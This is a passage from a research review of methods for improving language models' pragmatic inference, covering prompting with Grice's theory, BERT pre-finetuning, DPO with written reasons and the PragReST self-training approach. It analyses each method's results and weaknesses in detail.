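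Sato and colleagues came closer to such a control by comparing a summary of Grice's theory with a plain instruction to think step by step, without worked examples. On 520 items from Hu and colleagues, every model scored higher with the summary than with the better of two baseline prompts, by 3.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.6 for phi-4. Accuracy improved most on irony. Longer prompts did not generally produce higher accuracy, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But part of the gains may come from the hint that the literal option is wrong.

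Kim and colleagues say that a model understands implicatures if people judge its responses appropriate. By that definition, a shortcut that always gave the right answer would count as understanding. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) draws a more careful conclusion. People rated a model's replies as more relevant when the prompt drew attention to implied intent, but the paper presents such prompting as a way to bring out that intent, not as a pure measure of the model's own competence.

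### Practice on related tasks

Most of the training research uses small models, which still have room to improve. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), for example, found that the best commercial models performed at about human level on Slovene pragmatics tests, while smaller open models did somewhat worse.

In an early attempt, *Investigating the Effect of Pre-finetuning BERT Models on NLI Involving Presuppositions*, Kabbara and Cheung (2023) first trained BERT on a task that seemed related to presupposition: classifying how two neighbouring pieces of text are connected, telling an orderly text from one with shuffled sentences, or detecting sarcasm. They then fine-tuned it on MNLI as usual and tested it on the nine presupposition sets in IMPPRES.

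| Training before MNLI | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8% |
| One of the three related tasks (two datasets each) | 45.7% to 47.4% |
| The same data with random labels | 41.8% to 44.0% |
| The same texts, filling in missing words | 39.8% to 45.7% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 42.6% |
| Finding names | 41.8% |

The controls suggest that the choice of task mattered and that extra text alone was not enough. But the gains are small, and BERT's results can vary a lot between training runs, while Kabbara and Cheung report only one score per set-up.

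The best result came from shuffled newspaper articles, but two of the nine sets account for about 22 of the 26 points gained. Both have hypotheses such as "Exactly one person disliked Veronica". Accuracy rose from 23% to 36% on one and from 11% to 21% on the other. Guessing would score about 33%, so most of the gain came from BERT making fewer errors on sets where it had scored below chance.

Kabbara and Cheung also looked at possession items that BERT got right only after the extra training, and over 95% were neutral pairs. For "That actor's politics didn't upset Nancy" and "Kenneth has politics", BERT first answered "contradiction", possibly because of the negation, and then switched to "neutral". The training may have weakened a negation cue, or it may just have made BERT more likely to answer "neutral", which it had done too rarely. After training on the task about connections between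 texts, BERT got 56 new items right in this set, but judging by the overall scores, it also got about 32 wrong that it had previously got right.

### Preferences and written reasons

Later work trained chat models directly on implicatures. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, build on a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that preference tuning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. In preference tuning, each training example has a preferred and a rejected answer. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

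−log σ(β × [ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)]), where ψ(answer) = log [P_now(answer) / P_before(answer)].

Here P_before is the probability that the original model gave the answer, and P_now is the probability after training so far. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that helps keep the model close to its original state. The error falls whenever the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, even if the preferred answer itself becomes no more likely. For example, if the preferred answer's probability stays at 0.3 while the rejected answer's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.02, the difference in brackets rises from 0 to log 10, about 2.3.

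Sravanthi and colleagues added written reasons to the answers. They took questions with indirect replies, such as "Can you make a cake?" answered by "Can birds fly?", and gave GPT-4o-mini the correct reading so that it could write a justification. For the rejected answers, a linguist wrote 50 templates of typical misunderstandings. The team then trained three very small models with and without the reasons. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

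| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning, answers only | Fine-tuning with reasons | DPO, answers only | DPO with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

When trained on answers alone, all three models scored higher with DPO than with fine-tuning, as in the study by Wu and colleagues. Training on reasons as well raised scores by 11 points on average, and Gemma matched the untrained Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 35 times larger. However, more than half of the average gain comes from fine-tuned Llama, which had scored lower after training on answers alone than with no training.

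Reasons helped less with DPO and lowered Gemma's score. Another dataset artefact may partly explain this. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred reasons, while the rejected ones came from 50 templates, so a model could tell them apart by style and reduce its error without learning anything about implicature. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest other causes, including DPO's weaker push towards preferred answers and Gemma's lack of earlier DPO training.

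They also tested Gemma on six tasks that were not part of its training. Fine-tuning with reasons beat fine-tuning on answers alone on all six, but the comparison overstates the benefit of reasons. On questions about what an expression refers to, the answers-only model scored 4, compared with 16 before training and 69 with reasons. Guessing would score far above 4, so the model was probably no longer giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learnt to say only "yes" or "no". In a related experiment with less training data, the team found that some answers-only output was unreadable. Compared with Gemma before fine-tuning, the model trained with reasons gained less than 2 points on each of two tests of figurative language and 7.5 on IMPPRES.

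### A model that writes its own exercises

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, tried to teach models the comparison at the centre of Grice's argument and the Rational Speech Act model, between what the speaker said and what they could have said. PragReST does this without human-written training data or a stronger model as teacher. For Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the process was as follows:

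1. The model wrote 6,000 exercises, each with a situation, a question and a short answer. They combined 1,000 everyday topics, such as healthy meal preparation, with six areas of pragmatics.
2. The same model judged whether each exercise was good. The researchers subtracted its probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes" and kept the better half.
3. The model solved the 3,000 remaining exercises with an instruction to consider how the speaker would probably have put a different message, and then to explain what the actual wording suggested instead. An untrained copy of the model checked the solutions against the answers from step 1, and 2,816 passed.
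4. The researchers fine-tuned the model on nearly all of these solutions but removed the instruction, so the model had to learn to reason this way without being told to.
5. The model then practised on the exercises by reinforcement learning, with the untrained copy again judging its answers.

In the last step, the model wrote eight solutions to each exercise. Each could earn up to one point for its format and two for a correct answer. The training method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward R with the other seven:

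advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all eight solutions have the right format and two are correct. Those two get a reward of 3 and the others get 1, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Training makes the correct solutions, with an advantage of 1.73, more likely and the others, with an advantage of −0.58, less likely. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the researchers removed such easy exercises beforehand.

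They compared the result with a version that went through the same process but learnt from a general instruction to consider the context, with no mention of alternatives:

| Qwen3-14B | Hu and colleagues' items | Yes-or-no exchanges | Metonymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained without alternatives | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| PragReST | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
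| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Metonymy is calling a thing by the name of something associated with it, as when "blue jacket" means a sailor. PragReST gained 5.5 points on average and came within a point of the human estimates on all three tests. It also gained 5.3 points with Gemma-4-E4B and 6.7 with GPT-OSS-20B. The trained Qwen models did about as well on mathematics and general knowledge as they had before training.

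### Comparing alternatives or avoiding the literal answer

The version without alternatives gained 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the comparison. PragReST's remaining lead is small. It is 1.2, 2.2 and 4.2 points on the three tests, which, judging by the percentages, amounts to 2 of 169 questions, 13 of 600 and 19 of 457. The standard errors of its scores are 2.7, 1.4 and 1.9 points. Both versions answered the same questions, so the differences may be more certain than these standard errors suggest, but Park and colleagues report standard errors only for the separate scores.

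The researchers also repeated PragReST's training, but apparently not that of the version without alternatives. PragReST gained an average of 4.9 points over three runs, which reduces its lead over the other version's single run from 2.5 points to 1.9.

The pattern across tests is also odd, because PragReST's lead was small on the test where it should be clearest if models had learned to compare alternatives. This fourth test, from *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), asks models to explain why a speaker would choose one utterance over another. Qwen3-14B scored 8.14 with alternatives and 8.07 without, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 7.62 and 7.60. The largest lead for Qwen3-14B was on metonymy, where knowing that "blue jacket" can mean a sailor seems more useful than considering what else the speaker might have said.

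The two versions also differed in whether they asked for concise reasoning. Only the instruction without alternatives did, so PragReST may have learnt from longer solutions.

An analysis of errors on the items from Hu and colleagues gives better support for PragReST. Errors from reading an utterance too literally fell by half, from 30 to 15, and failures to recognise the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22. These counts seem to cover both Qwen3 models, whose total errors fell by only a quarter, from 76 to 57.

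But a model could achieve this by learning to avoid literal answers, which are never correct on these items. PragReST's training would encourage that, because the instructions for writing and filtering exercises required every answer to go beyond the literal meaning. The training set should therefore contain no exercises in which the speaker just means what they say.

The errors that remained fit this explanation. Inferences that the context did not support and errors about how events in a story are connected did not become rarer. Park and colleagues conclude that models must also learn to check whether the context supports an alternative. Failing to check this is the same weakness as the over-interpretation in DRInQ. However, avoiding literal answers can't explain the gain on the yes-or-no exchanges, where both answers require an inference.

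Models also made many of the judgements behind these results. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into types, and its labels agreed with people's 82.6% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The untrained Qwen model that decided which solutions to reward agreed with people on 80 of 100 examples. People rejected 22% of the solutions it accepted. That check did not test whether the model-written reference answers were correct.

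The paper and its appendices include no partial-input or cancellation tests. The closest the paper comes to testing a new kind of situation is a set of courtroom cross-examinations, in which speakers do not fully cooperate. The trained models were sometimes better at recognising that a plain "Yes" had damaged the witness's side. But the correlation between Qwen3-14B's judgements of such damage and people's rose only from 0.047 to 0.062, both close to zero.

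A more direct test would change what the speaker could have said. Suppose Alex reports on the cookies using a form with only two boxes, "none" and "some". Ticking "some" does not suggest that any cookies are left, because the form has no box for "all". In the Rational Speech Act model, the speaker uses "some" whether Alex ate part of the cookies or all of them, so the probability of "not all" stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 3/4. A language model that compares alternatives should no longer infer "not all", while one that looks for a non-literal meaning would still infer it.

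### Learning the test

Park and colleagues also tried the two earlier training methods on Qwen3:

| | Qwen3-8B, Hu and colleagues' items | Qwen3-8B, yes-or-no exchanges | Qwen3-14B, Hu and colleagues' items | Qwen3-14B, yes-or-no exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Preference tuning, after Wu and colleagues | 67.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Written reasons, after Sravanthi and colleagues | 69.8% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 83.2% |

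Training on written reasons helped Qwen3-8B with the yes-or-no exchanges but not with the other tests. Its training data included the questions from those exchanges, with new replies written by GPT-4o-mini. The model seems to have learned this particular test, since a general improvement in pragmatic inference should have raised the other scores too. It probably became familiar with that kind of question and reply. It can't simply have memorized the answers, because the replies were new and "yes" and "no" were about equally common.

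The 2.5-point gain is modest, with a standard error of about 1.5 on each score, and Qwen3-14B gained only half a point. Both methods also needed changes to work with models that write out their reasoning. For the method that uses written reasons, the researchers attached GPT-4o-mini's explanations to Qwen3's own reasoning, and those explanations may have been worse than what Qwen3 could already produce. The poor results elsewhere could therefore reflect an unsuitable teacher model as well as training that taught too narrow a skill.

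PragReST's exercises did not come from any of the tests, so its gains can't be due to test questions appearing in the added training data. But like the test items, the exercises have a short situation, a question and an answer that goes beyond the literal meaning, and a model can learn the conventions of this format without having seen the test items themselves.

PragReST's training also can't have added much knowledge about people, because the model wrote all the exercises and solutions itself. It more likely made the model use its existing abilities more reliably. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* found that models already respond to pragmatic cues before any chat training, and that they get better at this as model size and training data increase. Ruis and colleagues' finding that general instruction training raises implicature scores also fits this view.

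### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The form of a model's written reasoning is weak evidence that the model made an inference rather than used a shortcut. Text-davinci-003 wrote about Juan's cooperation because its prompt contained two examples of such reasoning, and PragReST trained its models to write about alternatives. Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how much each solution used this kind of reasoning, and the types of error that fell most tended to be those where the ratings rose most. That is only a correlation across five types of error, and training on such solutions would be expected to raise the ratings.

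Sravanthi and colleagues checked whether Gemma's reasoning matched its answers. They found faulty reasoning in 3.6% of correct answers and correct reasoning in 29% of wrong ones. For example, one speaker asks about big plans for the weekend, and the other replies, "I have a number of things to do". Gemma wrote that the person probably had significant commitments but then answered "No". In such cases, the written reasoning clearly did not determine the answer.

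The low figure for correct answers does not show that the reasoning produced them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training reasons to justify answers it had been given. A model that chose an answer first and then wrote a justification to fit it would also show close agreement between the two.

The team then trained models on incorrect reasons to test whether the content of the reasons mattered. Some fine-tuned models' scores fell as low as 2, far below chance on a yes-or-no task. These models must have followed the bad reasoning to the opposite answer or stopped giving readable answers. The content of the reasons therefore affected training, but the experiment does not show that good reasons taught the models to infer what speakers mean. Reasons of the same length but unrelated to the question would have been a better control.

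Researchers could learn more by changing a trained model's reasoning while it is answering. They could replace its statement about what the speaker would otherwise have said and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Kou and colleagues did something similar when they cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short, which often changed its answer. Even if the answer depends on the reasoning text, the model could have produced that text by association.

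Tsvilodub and colleagues avoid part of this problem by putting the steps into an ordinary computer program. In one experiment, the program has to describe one object so that a listener can pick it out from several. Language models propose descriptions and judge which objects each one fits. The program then chooses a description that fits only the intended object, or prompts for more detail if there is none. Because the program carries out the comparison, the comparison does produce the answer.

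Across three experiments, the language models were good at proposing alternatives. As judges, they were better at intuitive assessments than at applying measures from linguistic theory. The errors left after PragReST's training also suggest that models can think of alternatives more easily than they can judge whether the context supports them.
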